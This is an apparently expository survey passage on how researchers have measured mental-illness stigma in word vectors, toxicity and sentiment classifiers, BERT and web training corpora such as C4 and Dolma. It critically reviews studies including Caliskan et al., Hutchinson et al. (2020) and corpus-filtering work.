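A large d could still arise by chance from the choice of words on the lists or, as *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) notes, from how the vectors are spread out. Caliskan and colleagues therefore added a permutation test. It pools the target words, divides them into two equal groups in every possible way, and recalculates the difference each time. The p-value is the share of regroupings that produce a larger difference than the original grouping.

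### What the test of mental and physical disease measured

One of the ten tests that Caliskan and colleagues ran was about illness. They took its word lists from a study of attitudes to depression by the psychologists Monteith and Pettit:

| Set | Words |
|---|---|
| Mental disease (X) | sad, hopeless, gloomy, tearful, miserable, depressed |
| Physical disease (Y) | sick, illness, influenza, disease, virus, cancer |
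| Temporary (A) | impermanent, unstable, variable, fleeting, short-term, brief, occasional |
| Permanent (B) | stable, always, constant, persistent, chronic, prolonged, forever |

In GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words of web text, the mental words were relatively closer to the temporary words and the physical words to the permanent ones. The effect size was 1.38. The p-value, rounded up, was 0.01, which means that at most nine of the 924 ways to split the twelve words into two groups of six gave a larger difference. Word2vec vectors trained on Google News gave almost the same result (effect size 1.30, p-value 0.012), but the association of young people's names with pleasantness disappeared in those vectors.

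The original test on 135 people had an effect size of 1.01, but Caliskan and colleagues warn against comparing that number with the effect size from word vectors. This is because the "subjects" in their version are words, and the vectors combine the writing of everyone who contributed to the corpus.

The test measured permanence, although a heading in the paper's supplement refers to "controllability". The words on its lists are about how long something lasts, and they don't cover violence, danger, homelessness or drugs. None of the six mental-illness words is a diagnosis, and five describe moods that anyone might have. The result shows that, in text, low mood is more strongly associated with being temporary than bodily disease is. This is a real stereotype and could encourage people to tell a depressed friend to wait it out, but it is very different from the stereotype that people with mental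 illness are dangerous.

Even this narrower reading needs some caution. "Chronic disease" is a stock phrase, which may bring "disease" closer to the permanent list, yet the physical list also includes influenza, which lasts only a week or two. All the mental words are adjectives and all but one of the physical words are nouns, so grammar may account for part of the gap. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) also cites a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that the association test systematically overestimates bias.

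Some of the confusion about the result comes from a 2016 draft. In it, Caliskan and colleagues wrote that they had replicated a finding that people with mental illnesses are more stigmatised than people with physical illnesses, but they gave no numbers for it. The published article makes only the claim about permanence. Bryson (2016) later added a note to her blog post about the draft, calling the published version "way better and more accurate".

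Millisecond's *Mental Illness IAT*, a ready-made association test for psychology experiments, measures how strongly people associate mental illness with danger. It is based on a 2015 study of Canadian psychiatrists. Caliskan and colleagues did not include it among the tests they replicated. An association test can detect only the biases its word lists cover, so *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) proposed generating the tests automatically. An American expert, for instance, might not think to check for prejudice against Indian surnames linked to caste.

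### When an association is a fact and when it is a prejudice

Caliskan and colleagues use "bias" for any prior information, including the harmless knowledge that flowers are pleasant. They call a bias "stereotyped" if it comes from parts of human culture known to lead to harmful behaviour. They call an action "prejudiced" if someone takes it because of such a bias. These definitions do not depend on whether the association is true.

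Caliskan and colleagues had good reason to leave truth out, because word vectors also pick up social facts. When they scored the names of 50 occupations by how closely their vectors were associated with women, the scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in those jobs in the United States. In the draft, they explain that this information would be useful for working out from old job advertisements who did which work, but harmful for judging job applicants. They conclude that "eliminating bias is eliminating information; eliminating prejudice takes more thought".

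The link between mental illness and homelessness fits this account well. A city needs to know about the link to plan its shelters, but a landlord who rejects an applicant because of it is acting on a prejudice. The landlord is also reversing the direction of the link. Word vectors do nothing to prevent this mistake because cosine similarity, like PMI, is the same in both directions.

The draft uses mental illness as its example of a hard case. It asks of the stigma result, "Is this a prejudice?", and asks who should decide whether to correct it. It leaves both questions open because ideas of prejudice change over time and differ between cultures. The definitions are most useful where someone makes a decision, and they help less with representational harm, such as the harm done by a story about a violent patient.

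### Four decades of news about disease

Sociologists have since used word vectors to study stigma more directly. *The Stigma of Diseases* (Best and Arseniev-Koehler, 2023) compared 106 health conditions in 4.7 million news items from 1980 to 2018. The items were newspaper articles and television and radio transcripts from American media, according to The Society Pages, a sociology website.

A 2022 version of the study, *Stigma's Uneven Decline* (2022), describes diseases as marked by connotations of disgust, danger, impurity and negative personality traits. Researchers usually turn a connotation into a scale by using opposites, a method that *NERO*, a paper on biomedical vocabulary, also describes. For immorality, they might average the vectors of words such as "wicked" and "sinful" and subtract the average for words such as "virtuous" and "innocent". The result is a direction running from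 good to bad:

direction = mean vector of the "immoral" words − mean vector of the "moral" words

The cosine between this direction and the vector for a disease measures how strongly the disease is associated with immorality in the text. Repeating the measurement with vectors from different periods shows whether the association has weakened. Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2019) had already argued in *The Geometry of Culture* for using word vectors in this way to study culture in historical text.

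In the 1980s, most diseases had strong negative connotations. Cancers, genetic diseases and other chronic physical illnesses have since lost most of theirs, but mental illnesses and addictions have not. Best and Arseniev-Koehler group these two with eating disorders as behavioural health conditions. These conditions and preventable diseases had the strongest connotations of immorality and bad character, while infectious diseases stood out for their connotations of disgust. The American Sociological Association's summary, *Stigma Has Declined for Chronic Diseases but Not for Mental Illnesses* (2023), says that judgments about the personality and morality of people with mental illness have persisted despite better treatments and powerful activism.

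The study's main strength is its comparison with other diseases. If journalists had become kinder about illness in general, the stigma of mental illness should have fallen too. The study also found no evidence that treating a condition as a medical matter affects its stigma, and its evidence on campaigning was inconclusive.

But the main finding for mental illness and addiction is about character, and a news story can present someone as weak or selfish without suggesting that he is violent. An average for all behavioural conditions may also hide differences between them, such as the one between depression and schizophrenia in British newspapers. Vectors have the same trouble with denials as word counts do.

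### Subtracting a bias

If a connotation is a direction in the vector space, it seems possible to remove it by subtraction. Bolukbasi and colleagues tried this for gender, using word vectors trained on Google News. Those vectors completed the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

They began with ten pairs of words that differ mainly in gender, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and took the difference between the vectors in each pair. The ten differences were not identical, but one direction accounted for most of the variation among them. They called it the gender direction, g. For every word that ought to be neutral, they then removed the part of its vector w that lies along g and restored the vector to its original length of 1:

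new w = (w − (w · g)g) ÷ length of (w − (w · g)g)

Suppose g is (1, 0) and the vector for "receptionist" is (0.6, 0.8). The part along g is 0.6. Removing it leaves (0, 0.8), and restoring the original length gives (0, 1). A further step adjusts the gendered pairs so that "receptionist" is exactly as close to "she" as to "he".

Bolukbasi and colleagues found that gender also affects how neutral words relate to each other. "Receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and they attributed 67 percent of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" to gender.

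Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed how much of this indirect bias survives correction. They took the 500 words that had leaned most towards "he" and the 500 that had leaned most towards "she", and had a program sort the corrected vectors into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters matched the original male and female groups for 92.5 percent of the words, compared with 99.9 percent before the correction. They then trained a second program on 1,000 labelled words, and it predicted the original leaning of 4,000 others with 89 percent accuracy, down from 98 percent. With vectors trained from the start to keep gender in a single number, accuracy on this second test was 97 percent.

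Words stay grouped by their old gender associations because subtracting one direction out of 300 changes how each word relates to "he" and "she" but barely changes most distances between other words. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A program that screens job applications could learn from such clues to prefer men, even without using a gendered word. Some of the grouping is legitimate, since nurses and caregivers do similar work. Gonen and Goldberg also chose the most strongly gendered words in the vocabulary, but the correction had clearly not made those words' old associations hard to recover.

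The geometrical argument applies to any single direction. If a developer removed a "danger" direction from the vector for "schizophrenia", the word would probably stay close to "psychotic", "deranged" and other words that appeared with it in crime reports. Neither team tested this, and the 92.5 percent result concerns gender, so it doesn't show how much of a psychiatric stereotype would remain.

The method is harder to transfer to mental illness. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggested that it might work for other biases, but there are many paired words for gender and few for mental illness, because writers seldom mention that someone has no diagnosis. Stigma also takes several forms, and according to *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication*, each leaves different traces in text. A single direction in the vector space is therefore unlikely to capture both condescending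 pity and fear.

A developer would also have to decide which words should be neutral. "Violent" fairly clearly should be, "medication" should stay close to "schizophrenia", and "homeless" is debatable. Caliskan and colleagues doubted this approach, which they called "fairness through blindness" in their draft. They preferred to leave the vectors unchanged and give systems explicit rules about acceptable behaviour.

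Language models such as BERT and GPT-2 soon made editing single word vectors less relevant. They calculate a new vector for a word each time it appears, based on its context, so no single vector contains everything they have learned about "schizophrenia".

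## The 2020 study that linked mental illness to guns, homelessness and drugs in online comments

Most early research on bias in word vectors and language models was about race and gender. Hutchinson and colleagues, six researchers at Google, named Caliskan and colleagues' test of mental and physical disease as the exception that covered disability. In their own study, they first tested three existing models for bias against disabled people: one that scores comments for toxicity, one that scores sentiment, and BERT. They then searched a collection of online comments for a possible cause and found mental illness linked to guns, homelessness and drugs. The model tests cover many disabilities, but the comment search covers only mental illness, and the evidence connecting the two is weaker than the abstract might suggest.

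### Replacing "he" and "she"

The researchers collected 56 English phrases for disabled people and sorted them using the style guides of three American organisations. They classed 22 as recommended, such as "a person with depression" and "a blind person". The other 34 ranged from "a disabled person" to insults. For comparison, they added "a person without a disability" and "a normal person".

The four recommended phrases for mental health were "a person with" followed by "a mental illness", "a mental health disability", "depression" or "schizophrenia". The only non-recommended ones were "an insane person" and "an emotionally disturbed person". The study put "a deranged person" in a different category, alongside dyslexia and ADHD, so the mental health results leave out some of the ruder words.

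Hutchinson and colleagues ran the phrases through a substitution test, which changes only the mention of a group and compares a model's responses. They took 1,000 random sentences containing "he" or "she" from a collection of Reddit posts and replaced the pronoun with each phrase. To use an invented example, "She moved to Ohio last year" would become "A person with depression moved to Ohio last year". The effect of the phrase is the new sentence's score minus the original's.

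The toxicity scores came from Perspective, a service that Google's Jigsaw unit built to help websites find abusive comments. It scores each text from 0 to 1, with higher scores for text that is more likely to be toxic. Recommended phrases raised the score by an average of 0.007 and non-recommended phrases by 0.057. For phrases about mental health, the increases were 0.02 and 0.07.

A moderator would want insults to score higher, but neutral sentences also scored higher when they mentioned mental illness. In the study's opening examples, "I am a person with mental illness" scored 0.62, while "I am a tall person" scored 0.03 and "I am a person" 0.08. A statement of support, "I will fight for people with mental illnesses", scored 0.54, against 0.14 for "I will fight for people".

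These gaps are many times larger than the average increase of 0.02. The diagnosis is nearly the whole content of "I am a person with mental illness", whereas in a Reddit post the other words presumably determine most of the score. The researchers also picked the short sentences as illustrations, so the average is a better guide to the usual effect, which is small. Recommended phrases for epilepsy, cerebral palsy and mobility even lowered the score slightly on average.

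Small shifts in score can still matter because websites act on cut-offs. A site that hides everything above 0.60 would hide "I am a person with mental illness", and a slight increase would also hide a comment that scored 0.59. Hutchinson and colleagues also consider sites where people make the final decision. If moderators review comments in order of score, those that mention disability may wait longer than others. Some sites ask writers to reconsider a comment that looks toxic, so a woman could be asked to rethink a description of her own illness.

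The second model, from Google Cloud, scores sentiment from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). Recommended phrases lowered the score by an average of 0.04 and non-recommended ones by 0.06. For mental health, the non-recommended phrases lowered it by 0.15, but the recommended ones lowered it by only 0.03, less than the 0.05 for "a person without a disability". That phrase is an imperfect control because it contains the word "disability", but "a normal person" also lowered the score, by 0.02. The sentiment test therefore gives little reason to think that recommended phrases for mental illness were a problem for this model.

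The phrase "a person with Down's syndrome" lowered the sentiment score by 0.14, but an old slur for the same people lowered it by only 0.01. Perhaps the slur appeared too rarely in the training text for the model to learn that it was an insult.

### The words BERT put in the blank

BERT learned by predicting missing words, so the researchers tested it with sentences that had a gap, such as "a person with depression is ___". They varied the subject to include relatives and friends, which gave seven versions of each recommended phrase, and collected BERT's ten most likely words for each gap.

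The researchers used the Google Cloud sentiment model again to score the words BERT had supplied. Because they had just shown that disability phrases could change the model's scores, they put each word into the sentence "A person is ___" instead of the original one. A negative score then reflected the word and not the disability.

"Punished" was the most frequent negative word, appearing for 29 percent of the sentences, followed by "forbidden", "cursed" and "banned" at about 9 percent each. The words with the lowest sentiment scores included "abnormal", "rejected", "suicidal" and "dangerous". The study does not match words to conditions, so readers cannot tell whether "dangerous" came from a sentence about schizophrenia.

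The results by category make that assumption riskier still:

| Phrases | Change in toxicity | Change in sentiment | Negative words from BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health, recommended | +0.02 | −0.03 | 19% |
| Mental health, non-recommended | +0.07 | −0.15 | not tested |
| Mobility, recommended | −0.01 | −0.11 | 35% |
| Hearing, recommended | +0.03 | −0.02 | 28% |
| "A person without a disability" | 0.00 | −0.05 | 18% |

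BERT supplied far more negative words for wheelchair users and deaf people than for people without a disability. For people with mental health conditions, the difference was one percentage point. BERT supplied only 70 words for the control phrase (ten for each of seven sentences), so one point is less than one word. An earlier version of the study, *Unintended Machine Learning Biases as Social Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* (2019), gives the control figure as "around 15%" in the text but 18 percent in its table. With the lower figure, the gap would be about four points, which is still small next to the one for mobility.

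Sentiment is a crude measure, and BERT might have linked mental illness to guns or homelessness without producing more negative words overall. The study has no other test of BERT that could show such a link.

### Choosing the comments

To explain the models' biases, Hutchinson and colleagues wanted to know what other subjects come up when people write about disability. They needed a large set of texts with mentions of disability already labelled, and knew of only one, which Jigsaw had released in 2019 for a competition to build fairer toxicity detectors. In 405,000 of its online comments, people had labelled any mention of a physical disability, an intellectual or learning disability, a psychiatric or mental illness, or another disability.

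Mental illness came up in 4,889 comments. Each of the other three types had fewer than 100, too few to study, so the analysis doesn't cover how people write about blindness or wheelchairs.

Of the comments mentioning mental illness, 1,030 (21 percent) carried a "toxic" label, compared with 8 percent of the whole dataset. This difference has more than one possible cause. Some people use "mentally ill" as an insult, and their comments would count as mentioning mental illness. Labellers may also have been more ready to judge a comment toxic when it was about mental illness.

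The difference can distort a comparison of vocabulary. If a fifth of one group of comments is toxic and only a twelfth of the other, swear words will look typical of comments about mental illness merely because they are typical of toxic comments. To avoid this, the researchers built four groups of 3,859 comments each, matching the number of non-toxic comments about mental illness. They repeated the 1,030 toxic comments about mental illness at random until there were 3,859, then drew 3,859 toxic and 3,859 non-toxic comments that did not mention a disability. The final sample had 15,436 comments.

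With this design, toxicity can't explain a difference in vocabulary. But the sample no longer represents the real comments, because half of its comments about mental illness are toxic, compared with a fifth originally. It therefore overstates the link between guns and mental illness if people mention guns mostly in toxic comments about mental illness, and understates it if they do so mostly in non-toxic ones. The study doesn't report results for toxic and non-toxic comments separately.

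### The log-odds z-score

The next step was to find words that were more common in the comments about mental illness than in the others. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) had developed a method for this kind of comparison in *Fightin' Words* to study how Democrats and Republicans in the US Senate talk about the same topic.

They showed that simple methods go wrong in opposite ways. Subtracting one party's rate of use from the other's favours very common words. In speeches on abortion, this method ranks "to" among the most Democratic words and "the" among the most Republican. Dividing one party's odds of using a word by the other's favours rare words. By that measure, variants of "baby" were 5.4 times as Republican as Democratic, which makes sense, but "April" scored even higher, at 7.4 times.

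Monroe and colleagues start from the odds but also take account of how much evidence there is for each word. Suppose a word occurs a times among the A words of one group of texts and b times among the B words of another. Then:

difference = ln[(a + k) ÷ (A + K − a − k)] − ln[(b + k) ÷ (B + K − b − k)]

variance ≈ 1 ÷ (a + k) + 1 ÷ (b + k)

z = difference ÷ √variance

Each expression in square brackets is the word's odds, its number of uses divided by the number of all other words. The logarithm makes the measure symmetrical, so a word five times as common in the first group scores as far above zero as a word five times as common in the second scores below it. The prior, k, works like a few imaginary uses of the word added to both groups, and K is the total of these imaginary uses for all words. Without a prior, a word that one group never uses would have an infinite score. Hutchinson and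 colleagues do not state which prior they chose.

In an invented example with no prior, two groups contain 500,000 words each, and one word occurs 200 times in the first group and 40 times in the second.

difference = ln(200 ÷ 499,800) − ln(40 ÷ 499,960) ≈ 1.61

variance = 1 ÷ 200 + 1 ÷ 40 = 0.03

z = 1.61 ÷ √0.03 ≈ 9.3

If a word were equally common in both kinds of text, its z-score would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5 percent of the time, and a score as high as 9.3 would almost never occur by chance.

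If the word instead occurs 5 times in the first group and once in the second, it is still five times as common in the first and the difference is still 1.61. But the variance is now 1.2 and z is only about 1.5, because six uses are too few to establish anything. A very common word with 20,000 uses in one group and 19,000 in the other has a z-score of about 5, although the gap is only 5 percent.

A z-score therefore reflects both the size of a difference and how certain it is that the difference exists. It does not show how many times more common a word is.

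### What the scores showed

Hutchinson and colleagues scored every word and two-word phrase in the comments, read through the 100 that were most typical of mental illness, and sorted most of them into five categories. They printed the top ten in each. The earlier version of the study also gives the average score for each ten:

| Category | Highest-scoring terms | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | "mentally ill" 23.1, "mental illness" 22.1, "mental health" 21.8 | 14.3 |
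| Social | "homeless" 12.2, "guns" 8.4, "gun" 7.9, "drugs" 6.2 | 6.5 |
| Linguistic | "people" 9.0, "person" 7.5, "or" 7.1 | 6.2 |
| Treatment | "help" 9.7, "treatment" 9.6, "care" 7.6 | 5.8 |
| Infrastructure | "hospital" 6.3, "services" 5.3, "facility" 5.1 | 4.2 |

The top category was bound to rank first, since comments that mention mental illness will contain phrases such as "mentally ill". More interestingly, social terms ranked second, ahead of treatment. The remaining social terms were "homelessness", "drug", "alcohol", "police", "addicts" and "firearms", with scores from 5.5 down to 4.7.

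The social terms averaged only slightly higher than the treatment terms, and the difference comes from "homeless". Without that word, their average would be 5.8, the same as for treatment. "Help" and "treatment" both scored higher than "guns", so a reader of these comments would have seen plenty of talk about getting people care. A z-score is a poor measure of the size of an effect, as the linguistic category shows. The word "a" scored 6.2, the same as "drugs", but it is not as striking a feature of comments about mental illness.

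The study describes the three main social topics as homelessness, gun violence and drug addiction. "Gun violence" is an interpretation, because the ten social terms include "guns", "gun" and "firearms" but not "violence" or "violent". The score for "guns" would rise with a comment that blames a shooting on the attacker's illness, one that calls that explanation an excuse for avoiding gun control, or one about keeping guns away from someone who is suicidal. Word counts cannot separate these, though the second and third are very different from the stereotype of the dangerous patient.

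Repeating comments also made the scores look more certain than they were. In the invented case, copying every text 3.75 times would turn 200 and 40 uses into 750 and 150. The difference would stay at 1.61, but the variance would fall from 0.03 to 0.008 and z would rise from 9.3 to 18 without any new text. The scores grow with the square root of the number of copies, and √3.75 is about 1.94. Hutchinson and colleagues repeated toxic comments to increase their number 3.75 times, from 1,030 to 3,859, but did not do this for the other three groups. Their scores can therefore be too high by a factor of up to about 1.9, though the factor must be lower for most words.

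The social terms all stay above the significance threshold of 1.96 even after the largest correction. The score for "homeless" falls from 12.2 to 6.3, for "guns" from 8.4 to 4.3 and for "drugs" from 6.2 to 3.2. "Addicts" and "firearms", which score lowest on the list, both fall from 4.7 to 2.4. Some infrastructure terms, including "institutions", "programs" and "ward", fall below the threshold.

The scores also overstate certainty in a way that is harder to correct. The formula treats every use of a word as separate evidence, but someone who has written "guns" once in a comment is likely to write it again. The researchers also tested every word and word pair in the sample, so many would have passed 1.96 by luck. The scores for "homeless" and "guns" are well above that threshold, but a corrected score of 2.4 is less convincing.

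### From the comments back to the models

In this dataset, people writing about mental illness brought up homelessness, guns and drugs more often than people writing about other things. Hutchinson and colleagues suggest that patterns of this kind shape how models represent disability and "may be contributing" to the biases they found in the first part of their study. Elsewhere they go further and call social biases in the data "a likely explanation".

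The explanation is incomplete for BERT, because Google trained the model on English Wikipedia and a large collection of books, not on these comments. Books and encyclopedia articles may well contain the same associations, but the study didn't cover them. Novels, for instance, might have more asylums and fewer gun-control arguments, and Wikipedia might have more about diagnosis and treatment.

The study's strongest evidence of bias in BERT also concerns different groups of people from its strongest evidence of bias in text, so the text does little to explain BERT's output. BERT produced negative words most often for mobility, cerebral palsy and short stature, but the dataset had too few comments about physical disability to analyse. The comments covered mental illness, for which BERT produced barely any excess of negative words.

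The toxicity model is a better candidate. Jigsaw built Perspective and also released the comments, and the study describes the dataset as one that developers use to build such models. In the dataset, 21 percent of comments that mention mental illness are labeled toxic, against 8 percent of all comments. Unless something else in the training corrected for this, a model trained on labels like these could learn to treat the mention itself as a sign of toxicity. That would help explain the score of 0.62 for "I am a person with mental illness", which doesn't mention guns, drugs or homelessness. But this explanation depends on the toxicity labels and doesn't require the list of social terms. The study also doesn't establish that Perspective was trained on these comments.

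A direct test would have to count the same words in the text a model actually learned from, then change that text, retrain the model and check whether its output changed. Training a model twice is expensive, and in 2020 researchers did not routinely study bias this way. How developers assemble their corpora from the web determines whether anyone outside the company can count the words.

The word "over-represented" can also mislead, because it compares these comments with other comments, not with the world. Mental illness is much more common among homeless people than among others, so even well-informed comments about it would probably mention homelessness more often than comments on other subjects. Hutchinson and colleagues acknowledge that the associations are "perhaps not surprising" and that the mental health of homeless people is often a subject of public debate. They worry that a model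 may carry the negative tone of these topics over to anyone with a diagnosis, which is a reasonable concern whether or not the comments are accurate.

They also acknowledge that they studied only English and relied on American norms about wording. This matters more for guns than for the other two topics. In a country with few guns and little debate about them, comments on mental illness might still include "homeless" and "drugs" but not "firearms".

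### How later papers repeated the finding

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) contains the best-known restatement of the finding, calling guns, homelessness and drugs "overrepresented in texts discussing mental illness". It also gives an example of bias from BERT, which links disability to more negative words. The paper is better known for arguing that language models were becoming too large for anyone to know what was in their training text.

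"Texts" is much broader than a few thousand online comments from one dataset, but the wording comes almost unchanged from the abstract that Hutchinson and colleagues published in July 2020, which also says "texts" and never mentions comments. Anyone who read only the abstract would not have learned that the finding was limited to comments from one dataset, or that the comparison was with other comments.

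*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* makes a firmer claim about causes than the 2020 study did. It introduces the example by saying that many studies "conclude" that such biases reflect the training data, whereas the 2020 study only called biases in the data a likely explanation. It also puts the BERT result and the comment result in the same sentence, so readers could easily assume that the comments were part of BERT's training text.

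Unfamiliarity with the original study cannot explain this. Bender's (2022) lecture slides, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, list Ben Hutchinson and Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, the 2020 study's first two authors, among the people who worked on the stochastic parrots paper. Their names are missing from the published version because Google did not allow its employees to appear as authors. The slides also describe the paper as a survey with no new data analysis or experiments, so citing both papers for the link between mental illness and guns counts the same evidence twice.

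Bender, Gebru and colleagues make better use of the 2020 study's toxicity results, citing them as a reason to distrust automatic measurements of how offensive a language model's output is. The evidence supports this use well. Researchers often make these measurements with a scorer such as Perspective. If the scorer rates sentences as more toxic when they mention disability, a model that writes a kind story about a man with depression could look worse than one that never mentions such people.

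Two influential surveys of risk from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, do not mention the finding. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) describes 21 risks and puts stereotyping first. It says that models learn to match the patterns in their training text, including unfair ones, and it lists ability among the traits that can lead to discrimination. But its examples of stereotypes in language models are about religion, gender, race, nationality and occupation. One is that GPT-3 completed an analogy about Muslims with "terrorist" in 23 percent of test cases. The conference version by Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues (2022), *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, covers much the same range of evidence and also has no example about mental illness.

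Both surveys contain a general argument that would apply to mental illness, but neither includes evidence that it does, so it would be a mistake to cite them for the association between mental illness and violence.

*DisaBench* (2026), a set of tests for harm to disabled people, cites the study for a different finding, that toxicity classifiers give "disproportionately negative scores" to text that mentions disability. Its summary of the study does not mention the comments. This description is closer to what the researchers measured directly, but it is a little too broad, since they tested one toxicity model and one sentiment model, and the average effect of the recommended phrases on toxicity was only 0.007.

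The toxicity test can't be repeated on the original service after December 31, 2026, when Perspective will stop running, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

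## From web corpora to generated sentences, 2020–2023

BERT was trained on books and Wikipedia, but most of the larger models that followed it were trained mainly on web text. Dodge, Sap and colleagues note in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) that filtered web pages supplied 60 percent of the training text for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI did not release that corpus, so nobody outside the company can count how often it mentions schizophrenia and violence together.

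Researchers can make such counts in open corpora, two of which have unusually detailed documentation. C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which Google built to train its T5 model, contains 156 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Dolma, from the Allen Institute for AI, is about twenty times as large. In *Dolma*, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) describe how they made the corpus and what they removed.

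### How a crawl becomes a corpus

C4 and Dolma both start from Common Crawl, a collection of more than 250 billion web pages that goes back to 2007. C4 uses one snapshot from April 2019, while Dolma uses 25 snapshots from 2020 to 2023.

The crawl limits what a model can learn about mental illness. Servers in the United States hosted 51.3 percent of the C4 pages that Dodge and colleagues sampled. Server location is only a rough guide to where the writers live, but it suggests that American arguments, including those about guns and mental illness, are well represented in the corpus. The New York Times and the Los Angeles Times are among C4's 25 largest sources, so news coverage of the kind that Corrigan and McGinty studied is part of the training text.

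Dolma supplements its web pages with 89 billion tokens from Reddit, 70 billion from scientific papers and 6 billion from books. Papers on schizophrenia mostly describe people as patients. Most of the books were published before 1927, when "lunatic" and "cripple" were ordinary words.

Most of what the crawl collects never reaches a model. For Dolma's web pages, the main steps removed the following shares:

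| Step | Share removed |
|---|---|
| Language filter and removal of very common paragraphs | 84.2% of the text, by size |
| Pages with the same web address | 53.2% of documents |
| Identical documents | 14.9% of the remaining documents |
| Quality rules | 15.2% of characters for one set of rules, 22.7% for another |
| Toxicity filters | 5.5–7.3% |
| Identical paragraphs | 18.7% of paragraphs |

The shares don't add up, because each has its own base and several filters can mark the same text.

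The language filter keeps pages that a program recognises as English with a probability of at least 0.99 for C4 and 0.5 for Dolma. A strict threshold could exclude text by people who write unusual English, such as some deaf people whose first language is a sign language, but neither team tested this.

Quality rules keep text that resembles ordinary prose. C4 drops lines that don't end in punctuation and pages with fewer than five sentences. Dolma has a similar punctuation rule and also drops pages of fewer than 50 words. A newspaper report of a stabbing easily passes these tests, but someone's forum post about their bad week on new medication, written in short lines without full stops, may not. The rules don't mention disability, but they are more likely to keep professional writing about disabled people than casual writing by them. Soldaini and colleagues, who created Dolma, object to the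 word "quality" and call the criteria behind such filters "inherently ideological".

The Reddit data included only comments of at least 500 characters with at least three votes. This filter would remove most of the short replies in a support group, and comments in small groups would be less likely to get enough votes.

Some developers also train a program to prefer pages that resemble a trusted source. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, compared two such filters with five filters for offensive text. They drew five samples of about 103,000 pages each from a 2024 crawl and identified the sentences and documents that named a real person. The filter that favored pages resembling those linked from Reddit removed 44.6 percent of the material about Western men and 33.1 percent of the material about Western women. C4's list of banned words removed far less, but it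 removed more of the material about Western women (4.2 percent) than about Western men (2.3 percent).

Filters that developers present as neutral can change a corpus much more than filters meant to remove harm, and in a different direction. Stranisci and Hardmeier looked only at gender and origin, so they did not establish in which direction each filter changes text about disability.

### Banned words, toxic sentences and duplicates

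C4 discards a whole page if it contains a single word from a list that includes "sex" and "porn". The list was originally meant to keep a search engine from suggesting rude words. Dodge and colleagues published a version of C4 without this filter, so its effect is easy to measure. The filter removed 30 million of 395 million pages, or about 8 percent, but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens, or 21 percent. On average, the removed pages were more than three times as long as those that were kept.

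A long page is more likely to contain a banned word. For example, the filter would remove a hypothetical essay of several thousand words about living with bipolar disorder if it once mentioned that lithium had affected the writer's sex life, but would keep a short crime report about someone with the same diagnosis. Dodge and colleagues found medical and legal pages among those excluded. In a sample of 100,000 excluded pages, only 31 percent belonged to groups that were largely sexual.

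They also found that the list removed 42 percent of pages in African American English and 6.2 percent of those in white-aligned English. It was most likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation. Of 50 removed pages mentioning "gay", 36 percent were neither offensive nor sexual.

Dolma filters out single sentences instead of pages. Soldaini and colleagues trained two classifiers, one for hate and one for sexual content, on comments released by Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective. If their hate classifier shares the bias that Hutchinson and colleagues found in Perspective, it will delete some harmless sentences because they mention mental illness. Soldaini and colleagues found little difference in its results across Reddit forums from different countries, but they report no check for disability.

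The filter deletes any sentence that scores above 0.4, which removed between 5.5 and 7.3 percent of the text (the paper's data sheet gives a lower figure, 1.01 percent). With a threshold of 0.0004, it removed about a third. Models trained on the more heavily filtered text did better on standard tests, and Soldaini and colleagues rejected the stricter setting only because it left too little text. They planned to use stricter thresholds in later versions. At those thresholds, a small bias in the classifier would remove many more sentences by disabled writers.

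Removing duplicates should make the corpus more accurate. If twenty websites carry the same news agency report of one killing, the copies inflate the apparent link between psychiatric diagnosis and violence. Dolma's method catches exact copies, so it would remove most of these. But if twenty newspapers each write their own story about the killing, all twenty stories stay in the corpus.

Soldaini and colleagues state that they "did not attempt to alter distribution of social groups in Dolma", because correcting social biases in such large datasets remains difficult. Dolma's filters still alter that distribution in ways that no one chose.

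These studies also do not show the result for mental illness. Dodge and colleagues searched C4 for 22 kinds of identity term, covering gender identity, sexual orientation, race and religion, but not disability. Neither they nor Soldaini and colleagues report how often "schizophrenia" appears near "violent", although anyone with enough storage can download both corpora and count.

Developers of commercial models disclose much less about how they filter training text. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports and found no mention of filters for harmful text in the reports for GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3.

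### Where word counts and stereotypes rise together

Several studies have examined whether stereotypes are common in training text and whether models favor the common ones. All their evidence is correlational.

Bhatt, Dev and colleagues (2022), in *Re-contextualizing Fairness in NLP*, studied stereotypes in India. They paired names of regional and religious groups with words for jobs, habits and character, such as "Bihari" with "labourer" or "Tamilian" with "mathematician". Six Indian annotators judged which of the 3,852 pairs were stereotypes widely held in society. The researchers counted how often the two words in each pair occurred in the same sentence in Wikipedia and in a corpus of Indian news and magazine articles.

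The more annotators who called a pair a stereotype, the more often its words appeared together, and the words in pairs that no annotator considered a stereotype appeared together least often. Two language models showed much the same pattern when filling in a blank in a sentence about each group. MuRIL produced more of the stereotypes than a similar model trained on less Indian text.

The selection of pairs weakens this result a little. Bhatt and colleagues kept only pairs that occurred together at least once in the news corpus, so stereotypes that people hold but rarely write down could not appear. Three or more annotators agreed on only 67 pairs.

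A more basic difficulty is that the text and the annotators' judgments may both reflect facts about the world. Most annotators called the pair "Jain" and "vegetarian" a stereotype, but vegetarianism is also a central practice of Jainism. A count of how often "mental illness" appears with "homeless" would have the same problem. Bhatt and colleagues describe how Indian films mock disability or present it as a punishment, but they did not measure stereotypes about disability.

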